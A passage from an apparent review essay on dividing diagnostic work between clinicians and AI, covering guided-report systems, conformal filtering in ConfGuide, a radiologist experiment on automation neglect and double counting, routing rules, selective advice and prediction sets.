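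The result for Llama 3 70B is the hardest to apply to a hospital, because the same model played both the assistant and the clinician. The summary gave the model no new information in its role as clinician, since it could have read the same two documents itself. Its improvement must come from writing out an assessment before assigning codes, or from working with a tidier text. Language models often benefit from such a step, but a doctor who already thinks through a file before making a diagnosis might not.

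Adding the radiology report to the triage note also lowered the category-level micro F1 of three of the four simulated clinicians, with Llama 3 8B falling from 0.05 to 0.02. A competent doctor should do at least as well with an X-ray report as without it. Part of MedGellan's advantage may therefore come from the models' trouble with raw notes that doctors read every day.

The clinician also depends more on the machine in MedGellan than in SLOG, because SLOG's simulated clinician has the image as well as the text. If MedGellan's assistant leaves a relevant symptom out of the summary, the clinician never learns of it.

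### ConfGuide: choosing which findings to discuss

ConfGuide also uses chest X-rays and aims to make guidance shorter and better organised. A predictor scores each of the 14 labels from 0 to 1. Labels that score at least a threshold t are flagged, and the rest count as absent. MedGemma, a Google model for medical text and images, then writes arguments for and against each flagged label, and the clinician accepts or rejects the label.

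To set the threshold, Banerjee and colleagues use conformal risk control, a method for keeping the average of some loss below a chosen limit α. Their loss is the false negative rate. For calibration image i, Lᵢ(t) is the share of the image's true labels that score below t. An image with four true labels, one of them below the threshold, has a loss of 0.25. Lowering t flags more labels, so the loss can only fall or stay the same. The method picks the highest t for which

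[ L₁(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + 1 ] / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the next patient's image, which is not in the calibration set. With α at 0.45, the average loss on the 202 calibration images in this experiment must be no higher than about 0.447.

The resulting guarantee holds on average over patients who resemble the calibration set. The false negative rate for a particular patient or disease may still exceed α, and the guarantee can fail if the hospital's patients or scanners differ from those in the calibration set. It also covers only the flagging stage, so the clinician may still reject a true finding.

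Banerjee and colleagues tried a range of limits and found four stretches on which the loss stayed flat:

| Limit α | Average false negative rate | Average labels flagged, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10–0.15 | 0.09 | 11.6 |
| 0.35–0.40 | 0.32 | 8.5 |
| 0.45–0.55 | 0.43 | 7.3 |
| 0.65–0.70 | 0.50 | 4.5 |

They set α to 0.45 because that value begins the longest range over which small changes in α make little difference. This makes the setting stable, but does not show whether a false negative rate of 0.43 is acceptable in a clinic. None of the alternatives is attractive either, since the predictor must flag nearly every label on every image to bring the rate down to 0.09.

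On 500 test images the rate was again 0.43, and the clinician could not review anything below the threshold. The filter removed 487 of 1,392 true labels, but 228 of these were support devices such as tubes and 37 were "no finding", so the loss is less serious than it sounds. The filter removed 222 of the 1,069 true labels for abnormalities, or about 21 per cent. More than half of those 222 were for an enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the heart and the structures around it.

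ConfGuide therefore still separates responsibilities, like the arrangement it was supposed to replace, but by finding instead of by patient. Each image has 14 labels to decide, 7,000 in the whole test set, and the machine alone settles nearly half of them by marking them absent. The threshold also depends only on the predictor's scores, as in a reject option, and not on which findings the clinician is good at. The method does not require the filter's decisions to be final, and a hospital could let a radiologist viewing the image add back a finding that the filter had removed.

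The guidance is also fairly long. Banerjee and colleagues ask for two or three sentences on each side of each flagged label. At 7.3 flagged labels per image, that is about 29 to 44 sentences for one X-ray, and on average fewer than two of those labels are correct.

### How the simulated clinicians used ConfGuide's arguments

Two general-purpose models that accept images and text, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-VL-8B, acted as the clinician. Accepting every flagged label would give a micro F1 of 36.05. GPT-4o-mini reached 47.07 by checking the flagged labels against the image without guidance, and 50.76 when guided by arguments for and against them. Qwen reached 42.34 without guidance and 48.94 with it. For GPT-4o-mini, about three quarters of the improvement over accepting every flagged label came from having a second reader check them, and the rest came from the guidance.

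The guidance still helped overall. With it, GPT-4o-mini produced about 54 more true labels and about 80 fewer false alarms. Qwen lost 28 true labels but avoided more than 600 false alarms, which most hospitals would probably consider a good trade if the missed findings were minor.

A pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall, can be an emergency. Nine test images showed one, and the filter flagged eight of them, along with about 300 images without one. With guidance, both simulated clinicians, Qwen and GPT-4o-mini, rejected all eight true cases. Without it, Qwen accepted two and GPT-4o-mini accepted none. Nine cases are too few for a firm comparison, but they illustrate how a system can stay within the false negative rate promised for its first stage and still miss every case of a dangerous condition.

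The evidence of harm is stronger for oedema (fluid in the lungs), which was present in 78 images. The two simulated clinicians, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen, each identified 63 of these without guidance, but with guidance they identified 31 and 44 respectively. Oedema was fairly common in this test set, although Banerjee and colleagues say that the deterioration is concentrated in rare conditions. The arguments against oedema seem to have led both models to reject findings that they would have accepted from the image alone.

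Cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, shows the opposite pattern. Without guidance, GPT-4o-mini rejected about 27 of the 148 flagged cases. With guidance it apparently accepted all of them, since its precision and recall are identical to the filter's. Accepting them all worked better here because most of the flags were correct. But Banerjee and colleagues added the opposing arguments to stop clinicians from relying too much on automated flags, and for cardiomegaly the simulated clinician relied on the flags completely.

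Banerjee and colleagues also ran a pilot with two human clinicians, who made 15 decisions each. They report that ConfGuide helped the clinicians identify some conditions correctly but did not help with a minority, and that reliable conclusions need a large study. Thirty decisions could be enough to reveal a confusing layout or a useless kind of argument, but they are too few to detect a difference of a few points in accuracy, the size of most of the effects in the simulations.

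### What simulated clinicians leave out

Simulated clinicians are useful because they can make thousands of decisions under several conditions and don't remember a case when they see it again. A designer can use them to find faults, such as the oedema result, before taking up a doctor's time.

They are much less useful for showing how a doctor's judgement changes in response to a machine's guidance, which is the question that separates learning to guide from routing. Automation bias depends on trust, fatigue, time pressure and experience of the machine's past errors. A classifier that takes an image and a report as input has none of these. Its training determines how much weight it gives the report, so it might rely on guidance far more or far less than a radiologist would. It also cannot show whether guidance saves mental effort.

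Simulated clinicians also lack the private information that makes a human partner valuable. SLOG's simulated clinician has the image and the generated report, while a doctor might also know that the patient fell last week. Leaving out such information could make guidance look better than it is, because a doctor with other evidence needs guidance less, or worse than it is, because a doctor can use that evidence to catch a mistake in the text.

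A further difficulty with SLOG is that its surrogate and its simulated clinician share the same architecture. The surrogate learns to predict the errors of a similar model, and a doctor's errors are probably harder to predict. A generator trained on these predictions may learn wording that suits one classifier but has no particular value to a person. The term that rewards imitation of real reports limits this risk, and the text stayed about as close to radiologists' reports as before. Only the pulmonologist's results directly test whether the benefit carries over to a human reader, and they are mixed.

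### The missing comparison with learning to defer

Banerjee and colleagues present all three systems as solutions to the faults of routing, but their main results don't include a learning-to-defer system. They compare SLOG with other report generators, MedGellan with the original documents, and ConfGuide with its own filter, with and without the arguments. These experiments test whether one kind of input is better than another for a clinician who decides, but not whether that clinician, with the best guidance available, would outperform a rule that sends some cases to the machine.

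Comparing guidance with deferral in simulation would not have been hard. The SLOG experiment already produces a simulated clinician's answers for a tenth of the training set, and a learning-to-defer system could have trained on those. The same simulated clinician could have read the deferred images without guidance, while a predictor decided the others. Their total errors, plus a penalty for each image the clinician read, could then have been compared with the errors of a guided clinician who reads every image.

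For ConfGuide, the comparison would also need a clinician who sees the whole image and may mark any of the 14 labels. In the existing experiment, even the simulated clinician without guidance works from the filtered list, so the results do not measure what a clinician can do alone. MedGellan includes simulated clinicians who read the original documents unaided, but it has no arm in which the assistant's own diagnosis is final. Without results for the clinician alone and the machine alone on the same cases, nobody can tell whether any of these systems achieves complementarity.

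## The argument for giving each case to a human or a machine

Agarwal and colleagues made a comparison that is missing from the work on guidance. They measured the accuracy of radiologists alone, of a program alone, and of radiologists who had seen the program's predictions, all on the same X-rays. On average, the radiologists did no better with the predictions than without them, although the program was more accurate than most of them. The argument for routing starts from this result. On the whole, these radiologists could not combine the program's opinion with their own, and a second opinion helps only if the person who receives it can do that.

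### What the radiologists did with the predictions

In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues report on 227 professional radiologists and 324 past patients of Stanford's health system. Most of the radiologists worked for teleradiology companies, which read images remotely for hospitals, and 33 were staff at a Vietnamese health system.

The radiologists saw the chest X-ray in all four conditions, either alone or with AI predictions, clinical history or both. The predictions came from CheXpert, a program that estimates the probability of each of 14 findings from the image alone. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results.

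Each of the 159 radiologists in the largest group read 60 patients once, 15 in each of the four conditions. The 33 radiologists in Vietnam each read 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. Another 35 each read 50 patients without the AI's predictions and then again with them. The repeated readings show how the same radiologist judged the same patient with and without the AI.

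Many chest findings have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai to assess all 324 patients. They counted a finding as present if the panel's average probability was above 50 per cent. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with that panel. The main measure is the difference between a radiologist's stated probability and the panel's verdict, coded as 1 for present and 0 for absent. A radiologist who reports 30 per cent for a finding that the panel judged absent is off by 0.30. The average difference was 0.22. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

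Seeing the program's predictions closed 18.3 per cent of the gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the program's, but it did not significantly change the radiologists' distance from the panel. Clinical history reduced that distance by 4.0 per cent, which was statistically significant but amounts to less than 0.01 on this scale. So radiologists can use information that the program lacks, but in this experiment it helped them only slightly.

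Agarwal and colleagues compared the program with the radiologists using the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with a finding gets a higher score than one without it. The program's AUC was 0.85, better than 78 per cent of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined a radiologist's report with the program's prediction reached 0.88, so using both could improve on the program alone.

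The program's rank depends on who sets the standard. It beats only 43 per cent of the radiologists if the average opinion of the other participants (those who had the history but not the predictions) replaces the Mount Sinai panel. That standard probably favours the participants, since it comes from their peers. Still, the claim that the program is better than most radiologists is less secure than the claim that its predictions did not help them, which held up under the alternative standards the researchers tried.

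The average also combines benefits and harms. The predictions helped when the program gave a finding a very low probability and did harm when it gave a middling one. They also helped when the radiologist had been unsure and did harm when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was there.

### Underweighting and double counting

An ideal reasoner would never expect to do worse with extra information, so the harm must come from how radiologists use the predictions. Agarwal and colleagues describe this with a model of belief updating. Let q be the radiologist's probability before seeing the AI's prediction a, and p the probability afterwards. Then

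log[ p / (1 − p) ] = b · log[ P(a | present) / P(a | absent) ] + d · log[ q / (1 − q) ]

The ratio in the first term measures how strongly the prediction supports the finding. The weights b and d show how much the radiologist relies on the prediction and on their own reading. An ideal reasoner has b and d equal to 1 and calculates the ratio only among cases that already look the same to them, so that it reflects what the prediction adds.

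The radiologists departed from this ideal in two ways. First, they underweighted the prediction, with b estimated at 0.26 and d at 0.88. A prediction that should have multiplied the odds by 10 multiplied them by about 1.8. This is called automation neglect, and it occurred even though only 16 per cent of participants said they thought the AI was inaccurate. Second, they counted evidence twice when the prediction and their own reading came from the same image, the error described earlier as correlation neglect. Agarwal and colleagues use a broader term, signal dependence neglect.

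Counting the same evidence twice can make a radiologist overestimate the chance of disease, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 20 per cent of the patients sent for an X-ray have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 4. The radiologist notices a shadow that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. The odds become 1 to 1, or 50 per cent. The program's output depends only on the same shadow and is also 50 per cent. It adds no evidence, so the probability is still 50 per cent. A radiologist who treats the output as fresh evidence multiplies the odds by four again, arrives at 4 to 1, or 80 per cent, and so expects 80 out of 100 such patients to have pneumonia when only 50 do.

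Underweighting reduces this error but does not remove it. With b at 0.26, the radiologist multiplies by about 1.4 instead of 4 the second time, and ends at 59 per cent.

Double counting can even move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the radiologist puts the probability of pneumonia at 50 per cent, and the program, which picks up detail in the shadow that the radiologist cannot see, returns 33 per cent. Because the program has used all of the radiologist's evidence and more, the radiologist should come down to 33. But 33 per cent is higher than the 20 per cent of patients who have pneumonia in general, so a radiologist who treats it as fresh evidence doubles the odds and goes up to 67 per cent, or to about 54 with the estimated underweighting. Something similar happened in the experiment. When the program's probability was between 20 and 60 per cent, radiologists raised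 their estimates on average, where an ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

Only one of the two errors, double counting, can explain the harm. Agarwal and colleagues prove that seeing the prediction never worsens the decisions of a person who underweights it but gives their own evidence its proper weight. Such a person adjusts their estimate in the same direction as an ideal reasoner, but by less, so any prediction that changes their decision would also have changed the ideal reasoner's.

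The researchers sorted the radiologists' assessments by how the AI's evidence would look to someone who took it as independent:

| The AI's evidence, taken as independent, looks | Share of assessments | Change in distance from the panel | Change for an ideal reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker than it is, or equally strong | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Stronger than it is | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
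| To point the opposite way | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The observed changes, weighted by their shares, add up to about +0.002, so the predictions seemed to have no effect on average. The ideal changes add up to about −0.077, roughly a third of the average distance, although part of that may come from correcting radiologists who state their probabilities badly.

The estimates of b and d come from the 68 radiologists who read the same patients with and without the AI. Agarwal and colleagues found that a model with double counting fitted the radiologists' answers far better than the two models they tried without it. They had not pre-registered this part of the analysis, so it deserves a little less confidence than the finding that the AI's predictions did not help.

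### From the errors to a routing rule

Agarwal and colleagues then ask who should decide each case. Their rule looks at the program's prediction and picks the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. For each level of the prediction they estimate the average loss under all three options, and they choose the option that minimises

m · V + C

V is the expected loss from errors, measured in missed findings. A false alarm counts half as much as a missed finding, a ratio the researchers inferred from the radiologists' recommendations. The dollar cost of one missed finding is m. C is the cost of reading, which is $10 if a radiologist takes part (about what the researchers paid per patient) and zero if the AI decides alone. The sum mV + C is the system loss in dollars, with γ equal to 10/m.

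Like a reject option, the rule depends only on the program's output for each case. But it also accounts for how well radiologists do at each level of that output, which is the main idea of learning to defer.

A radiologist who sees the program's prediction is seldom the best choice, whatever the program predicts. When the program is confident that a finding is absent, its predictions help radiologists, but the program alone does better still and takes up nobody's time. When the program is unsure, radiologists outperform it, but they do best without seeing its prediction.

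For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists take part in more cases, up to 51 per cent, and they should read most of these without the AI's prediction. The version of the rule that minimises errors has a lower loss than radiologists reading every image alone, and saves $4.90 of their time per case.

Agarwal and colleagues say this advice holds "unless these mistakes can be corrected". They repeated the calculation for ideal reasoners and got a very different answer. Once a missed finding costs more than $100, the share of cases that should go to an assisted radiologist rises sharply. Even at $10,000, the AI would decide 21 per cent of cases alone, but only because an ideal radiologist would agree with it on those, so leaving them to the AI saves time. The experiment therefore shows that these radiologists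 were not good at combining these predictions with their own reading, rather than that two agents on one case are worse than one.

It is unclear how hard the mistakes are to correct. Participants made them even though they had watched a video, seen 50 example patients with the AI's output and passed a comprehension test, and about 60 per cent had used AI tools in radiology before. Months of practice with feedback might correct the mistakes, but the researchers say that testing this would need a different or longer study.

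The form of the advice may also matter. The radiologists saw only probabilities, without the evidence behind them. If they had read a sentence of guidance about a shadow at the base of the right lung, they could at least have seen that the program had used something they had already counted. This seems to me the best reply Banerjee and colleagues could make, but nobody has tested it in this setting, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to generative AI.

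A formula could also do the combining, as the one with an AUC of 0.88 did. But radiologists who knew that a formula would adjust their answers might start to exaggerate them, a problem the researchers leave for later work.

Nobody tested the routing rule on new cases. Agarwal and colleagues calculated it from readings by radiologists who received a mixture of easy and difficult cases. A radiologist who received only the routed cases would know that the program had been unsure about all of them, and might read them differently.

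### A test of the rule with fact-checkers

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, dealt with both problems by using one experiment to design a rule and another to test it. Members of the public judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web and earned more if they were accurate.

In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. With each statement, they saw the probability x that it was true, as estimated by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, and calibrated by the researchers. From the answers, the researchers estimated V(x), the share of statements that people judged correctly when the AI's probability was x. (This V is an accuracy, unlike the loss V in the radiology paper.) The AI alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The AI should therefore decide when that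 number exceeds V(x), and a person should decide otherwise.

People did better than the AI when it was unsure. When the AI gave a probability of 0.5, they were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the AI. When the AI was confident, they would have done better to copy it. People and the AI were equally accurate at probabilities of 0.33 and 0.69, so the best rule leaves a statement to a person only when the AI's probability lies between those values.

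The second stage tested five arrangements. In the registered plan, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, specified 2,000 participants who would each assess eight claims under every arrangement. The times below count a statement that the AI decides as zero seconds:

| Who decides | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy | Human time per statement |
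|---|---|---|---|
| AI if confident, otherwise a person who sees its prediction | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise a person alone | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| Always a person, who sees the prediction | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| Always a person, who sees one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| Always a person alone | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

Routing without any advice was 2.4 points more accurate than giving people advice on every statement, and it took about a third of the time. Adding advice on the statements left to people raised accuracy by another 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. It also took four more seconds per statement, partly because the best routing rule with advice leaves more statements to people.

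These results support routing for a different reason from the radiology experiment. Predictions about uncertain cases made the radiologists worse, but here they made almost no difference. The advice raised accuracy by about 3.5 points, so it was clearly worth giving if a person must make every decision. The argument for routing would therefore be of little use to a hospital that is not allowed to let a machine decide alone, but these figures would give it some reason to show clinicians the predictions.

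The two groups' errors also differed. Both gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement, but the fact-checkers did so mainly because they overrated their own information. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the neglect of the AI would add only 0.1. They suggest that professionals may know their own abilities and distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. This is a guess from two experiments that also differed in many other ways. The cause of the errors affects how to correct them, because people who distrust the AI need to learn about it, while overconfident people need to learn how reliable their own judgement is.

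Sharing decisions between a person and an AI may also have had little benefit in fact-checking. A formula that used both the person's answer and the AI's prediction reached 75.3 per cent, barely above the 74.9 per cent from the best rule. The radiologists' reports seem to have added more than that to the program's predictions. The results on Wikipedia statements are therefore not enough to conclude that combining a clinician's judgement with a program's would be no help on a difficult X-ray.

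The researchers also estimated the results with a much better AI, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, assuming people would respond to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. The new model alone is right on 86.4 per cent of statements. People who saw its prediction every time would be right on only 83.0 per cent. The best rule would still leave 13.9 per cent of statements to people, with an accuracy of 86.7 per cent, hardly better than the AI alone. As the machine improves, an argument for dividing cases between humans and machines can therefore become an argument for giving the machine nearly all of them. Someone who wants clinicians to keep a share of the decisions will eventually need a reason other than average accuracy.

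### Clinicians' time

Routing also spares clinicians from reading every case, which advice does not, and this advantage doesn't depend on anyone's biases. The radiologists took about 4 per cent longer when they saw the predictions. Advice saved the fact-checkers about four seconds per statement, compared with 32 seconds for routing.

At the radiologists' average of 2.8 minutes per patient, reading all 1,000 X-rays in the earlier invented example would take about 47 hours, or more than 48 if the radiologists also saw the program's predictions. Reading only the 300 that the program defers would take 14 hours. A department with too few radiologists would therefore have a good reason to prefer routing, even if assisted radiologists were as accurate as the routed system.

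Agarwal and colleagues got nearly the same results when they replaced the flat $10 with the time that radiologists actually spent at each level of the prediction. They checked this because the program might handle the easy images, which a radiologist could have read quickly.

A harder problem is that the calculation treats one finding at a time. If a program can rule out airspace opacity with high confidence but not a fracture, a radiologist still has to open the image. Suppose a program could safely settle 49 per cent of images for one finding and, independently, 49 per cent for another. It could settle both on only 24 per cent of images, and a general chest X-ray has many more than two possible findings. The estimated saving of $4.90 per case is therefore probably too high for general radiology. It is more plausible where the doctor has one question to answer, as in screening for a single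 disease. Some screening services have measured the effect on their workload directly.

### Rajpurkar and Topol's role separation

Rajpurkar co-authored the radiology experiment, and his 2025 editorial with Topol turns the same concern into advice for radiology departments. The editorial is an opinion piece that draws on research he took part in, so it does not independently confirm that research. According to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’ between AI*, they argue that merging the work of AI and radiologists into a single process can lead to both automation neglect and automation bias. Rajpurkar says in the RSNA release that complete automation is not optimal either.

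Two of the three models described earlier, AI-first and doctor-first, divide the tasks within a case. The experiment gives some support to the AI-first model if the program only prepares the patient's history, because clinical history was the only addition that improved accuracy on average. However, the radiologists in the experiment saw the original notes, not a machine's summary. RSNA also gives the example of a trauma centre that uses the AI-first model to review chest X-rays overnight. If the radiologist sees the AI's reading before making their own, they are receiving the kind of assistance that did not help in the experiment.

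The doctor-first model avoids the updating errors if the AI offers no opinion on the diagnosis, but it then loses whatever the AI could have added. The radiologist still reads every image, so any time saved has to come from the paperwork.

In Radiology Today, Rajpurkar calls the case allocation model the most promising. AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* lists three forms. In one, the AI rules out normal cases. In the other two, the risk or the complexity of a case determines which readers it gets. Ruling out normal cases fits the experiment's results best, since the program did better than assisted radiologists when it was confident that a finding was absent.

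Unlike the complete separation that Banerjee and colleagues criticise, this model has the AI and the radiologist handle some cases together. Because the proposal sorts cases by complexity and clarity, these would presumably include many of the unclear ones, where a bare prediction harmed the radiologists' performance most. Rajpurkar and Topol ask for pilot programmes that would measure accuracy, efficiency and later outcomes for patients. The people running these pilots would have to decide how the AI and the radiologist should work together on the shared cases. Of the possible arrangements, showing the radiologist the AI's probability has the least evidence in its favour.

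## Deferral with advice, second readings and pooled judgements

Rajpurkar and Topol leave open how a clinician and a program should work on the cases they share. Several designs for this shared work keep some division of labour. They differ mainly in when the clinician and the program exchange information, and in whether a person or a formula combines that information into a decision.

A radiologist who sees the AI's probability while reading the image, with no reasons attached, may count evidence twice if it is already reflected in the probability. To reduce this risk, a designer can attach reasons to the probability, withhold it until the radiologist has given an answer, or use a formula to combine the two judgements.

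### Guided deferral

Ordinary routing sends the clinician the cases that are hard for the machine, without anything the machine computed about them. Guided deferral sends the machine's tentative reading along with each of these cases. Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, built such a system for written reports of lower-back MRI scans. They agree with Banerjee and colleagues that deferral systems isolate the clinician, but object that giving guidance on every case brings back the workload that deferral removes.

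The program answers 18 yes-or-no questions about each report, one for each of three kinds of stenosis (a narrowing that can press on nerves) at each of six levels of the spine. For each question, a language model writes the best reason for a yes, the best reason for a no, a conclusion and a probability. In one sample, the report mentions a narrowed opening and a compressed nerve root at the lowest level, which the model gives as its reason for a yes. Its reason for a no is that the report never mentions stenosis by name at that level, and it gives a probability of 60 per cent. Strong and colleagues call this output guidance, but because it includes a conclusion, it is closer to a second opinion with reasons.

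A small classifier computes another probability, p, from the language model's internal activations. The program defers the questions with the lowest value of 2·|p − 0.5|, which is 0.1 when p is 0.55 and 0.96 when p is 0.02. This is a reject option, so it does not account for the clinician's skill. But the program does not specialise in the cases it keeps, so it can still advise on the others. Leitão and colleagues suggest making this possible in learning to defer by training the predictor on all cases before fitting the routing rule.

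The classifier's probabilities were much better calibrated than those in the written text, so a clinician who accepts the number in the text as stated is using the less reliable one. On 540 test questions, the expected calibration error (the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies) was 0.01 for the classifier and 0.27 for the text.

In a pilot study, 20 people answered the 30 test questions on which the program was least certain, about 5 per cent of the total. Each person answered first. Anyone whose answer differed from the program's was told so, read the guidance and could then change the answer. All 20 became more accurate with guidance, and they outperformed the program. Whether they changed an answer also depended on whether the program was right, so the reasons in the guidance may have helped them judge it.

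Participants in the pilot saw the guidance only after giving a first answer, and only if the program disagreed with it, so the pilot did not test guided deferral in its usual order. Its results support letting the human answer first at least as much as they support guided deferral. The pilot also had no comparison group that learned only that the program disagreed, so the reasons may have contributed little. The instructions explained what the levels of the spine are, which suggests that the participants were not spinal specialists. If a participant and the program made the same mistake, nothing prompted the participant to reconsider.

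Guided deferral also leaves most questions to the machine alone, and a clinician can still anchor on the machine's reading of a deferred case. The possible gain is modest if the clinician already does fairly well, as in the earlier X-ray example.

Clinicians may also differ in how much they gain from the same advice. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, let the routing rule choose both an expert j and a source of advice k, where "no advice" is one of the options. The rule picks the pair with the lowest value of

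(expected loss of expert j with advice k) + βⱼ + γₖ

where βⱼ is the fee for the expert and γₖ the fee for the advice. Suppose doctor A is wrong on 20 per cent of cases like this one alone and on 19 per cent with the program's reading, while doctor B is wrong on 24 per cent alone and 14 per cent with it. If both doctors cost the same and the reading adds 0.02, the totals without the doctors' fee are 0.20 and 0.21 for A and 0.24 and 0.16 for B. The case should go to B with the reading, although A is the better doctor without it.

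The training method needs every expert's unaided answer on every training case, plus their answers with at least some of the advice. These are easy to collect when the experts are programs. A doctor who has seen the advice cannot go back to judging the case without it, so a hospital would need long gaps between readings, as in the Vietnamese part of the radiology experiment. The rule also does not account for workload. If one doctor is best at everything, it sends that doctor every case, whereas Leitão and colleagues would save the best person for the hardest cases.

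### Judging first and seeing advice afterwards

A clinician who records a judgement before seeing the program's answer cannot have anchored on it. The program can then compare the two answers and show its own only if that is likely to help. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, by Gali Noti and Yiling Chen, gives a reason to be selective. In an earlier experiment, people made a prediction, saw an algorithm's prediction and could then revise their own. Their first prediction was better than the algorithm's 36 per cent of the time, and in about a third of those cases seeing the algorithm's prediction led them to make their own worse.

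Noti and Chen tested selective advice outside medicine. They asked 1,096 online workers to estimate how likely defendants were to commit a crime or miss their court date if released before trial. Each worker judged 50 defendants, and court records showed what had happened. The researchers had already trained a model on 6,250 human predictions to predict when an algorithm's estimate would be more accurate than a person's. In one group, participants saw the algorithm's estimate only when this model predicted it would be more accurate than theirs.

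The score below is 1 minus the squared error, averaged over predictions, so higher is better. Among defendants who broke their release terms, "missed" is the share whom participants rated low-risk. Among those who did not, "false alarms" is the share whom participants rated high-risk.

| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Score | Adopted the estimate exactly | Missed | False alarms |
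|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – | 36% | 53% |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% | 42% | 38% |
| On random cases | 0.755 | 68% | 44% | 39% |
| When the model expected it to help | 0.781 | 74% | 51% | 23% |
| Only when it really was closer to the truth | 0.825 | 72% | 38% | 20% |

Selective advice scored slightly better than constant advice, although participants saw the estimate in only 37 per cent of cases. The result in the last row cannot be achieved in practice, because it requires knowing the outcome in advance, but it suggests that a better model for choosing when to give advice could improve the score a lot. Selective advice did not beat the algorithm alone, which scored about 0.80, but it did beat the algorithm on a simpler score, 1 minus the error.

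Selective advice also produced roughly 100 fewer false alarms than constant advice but 30 more misses per 1,000 defendants, about a third of whom broke their release terms. The extra misses would worry a hospital. With these figures, constant advice would be the better choice if a missed disease is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. The model had learned only whose estimate was closer to the truth, so its training did not count a miss as worse than a false alarm. A medical version could weight the two differently.

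Participants responded more strongly to advice when it was rare. Within the group that saw it on random cases, those who happened to receive less of it followed it more often. Constant advice also made people imitate the algorithm. Participants without advice gave a risk of zero in 10.5 per cent of their predictions, and these predictions were more accurate than their average. The algorithm never gave zero, and participants who always saw its estimates almost never did either. Those who received selective advice gave zero 11 per cent of the time. If radiologists respond similarly, showing them a program's answer on every image could gradually remove the differences between their judgements and the program's that make it useful to combine the two.

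The design by Mazzoni and colleagues, in which the machine objects only after the person has decided, uses an explicit formula for when to object:

s = c(machine's answer) · r(machine) − c(person's answer) · r(person)

Here c is the machine's probability for an answer, and r reflects how often the same party's earlier answers of that kind became the final decision, with recent cases counting more. The machine objects if the answers differ and s is above a threshold. Suppose the machine gives pneumonia a probability of 0.7 and has an r of 0.9 for that answer, while the radiologist answers "no pneumonia" and has an r of 0.8 for that answer. Then s is 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.39.

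However, both records measure agreement with the person's final decisions, not with the truth. The machine also learns from those decisions, so a radiologist who always misses the same kind of faint fracture would train the machine to miss it too.

The same design lets the person put the machine in charge once its record is good enough. The machine then returns cases to the person when its confidence, adjusted for its record, falls below a threshold β, along with a random share of the others. In the simple version that Mazzoni and colleagues describe, this share is 1 − β, so with a threshold of 0.8 the person checks one in five confident cases. Raising the threshold for safety therefore reduces the share checked at random, which seems undesirable, but a hospital could easily set the threshold and the random share separately. Mazzoni and colleagues propose the design without testing it.

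*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes Modiste, a tool that chooses the form of support for each person and each case without first asking for a judgement. Modiste starts with no information about the person. It estimates how often they would be wrong on similar cases with no support, with a model's prediction, or with a summary of other people's answers. It generally picks the form with the lowest estimated error, but also tries forms it has less data on. After each answer, it updates its estimates according to whether the person was right.

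Bhatt and colleagues tested Modiste with 80 people, who classified pictures of animals or answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as biology and mathematics. They report that personalised policies were useful when people benefited from the available support. In simulations where personalising had no benefit, Modiste did as well as the best single form of support.

This kind of learning would be much harder in medicine. The tool needs the right answer soon after each decision, but a radiologist may wait months for a biopsy result or never learn the outcome. The tool also has to withhold the model's prediction on some real patients to learn whether a doctor does badly without it.

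Going first takes up the clinician's time in all these designs, because they still have to judge every case unless the machine later takes over. Selective advice saves only the time they would have spent on unhelpful output.

### Choosing within a prediction set

A program can also narrow the possible diagnoses to a shortlist, called a prediction set, and let the clinician choose from it. Conformal prediction is the usual way to decide the list's length, and it is related to the method that sets ConfGuide's threshold.

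The program first gives a probability to each possible diagnosis for n past patients whose true diagnosis is known. Each of these patients gets a score of 1 − p, where p is the probability the program gave to the true diagnosis. The scores are sorted in increasing order, and the cut-off q is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), with the position rounded up to a whole number. For a new patient, the set contains every diagnosis for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than q.

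With 99 past patients and α at 0.1, q is the 90th score. If q is 0.92, the set keeps every diagnosis with a probability of at least 8 per cent. If the program gives a patient 55 per cent for pneumonia, 30 for heart failure, 10 for a clot in the lung and 5 for something else, the set contains the first three. If it gives 95 per cent for pneumonia, the set contains only pneumonia.

Coverage is the chance that the set contains the true diagnosis. If new patients resemble the past ones, coverage is at least 1 − α, here 90 per cent, however good or bad the program is. A poor program produces larger sets, which help the clinician less.

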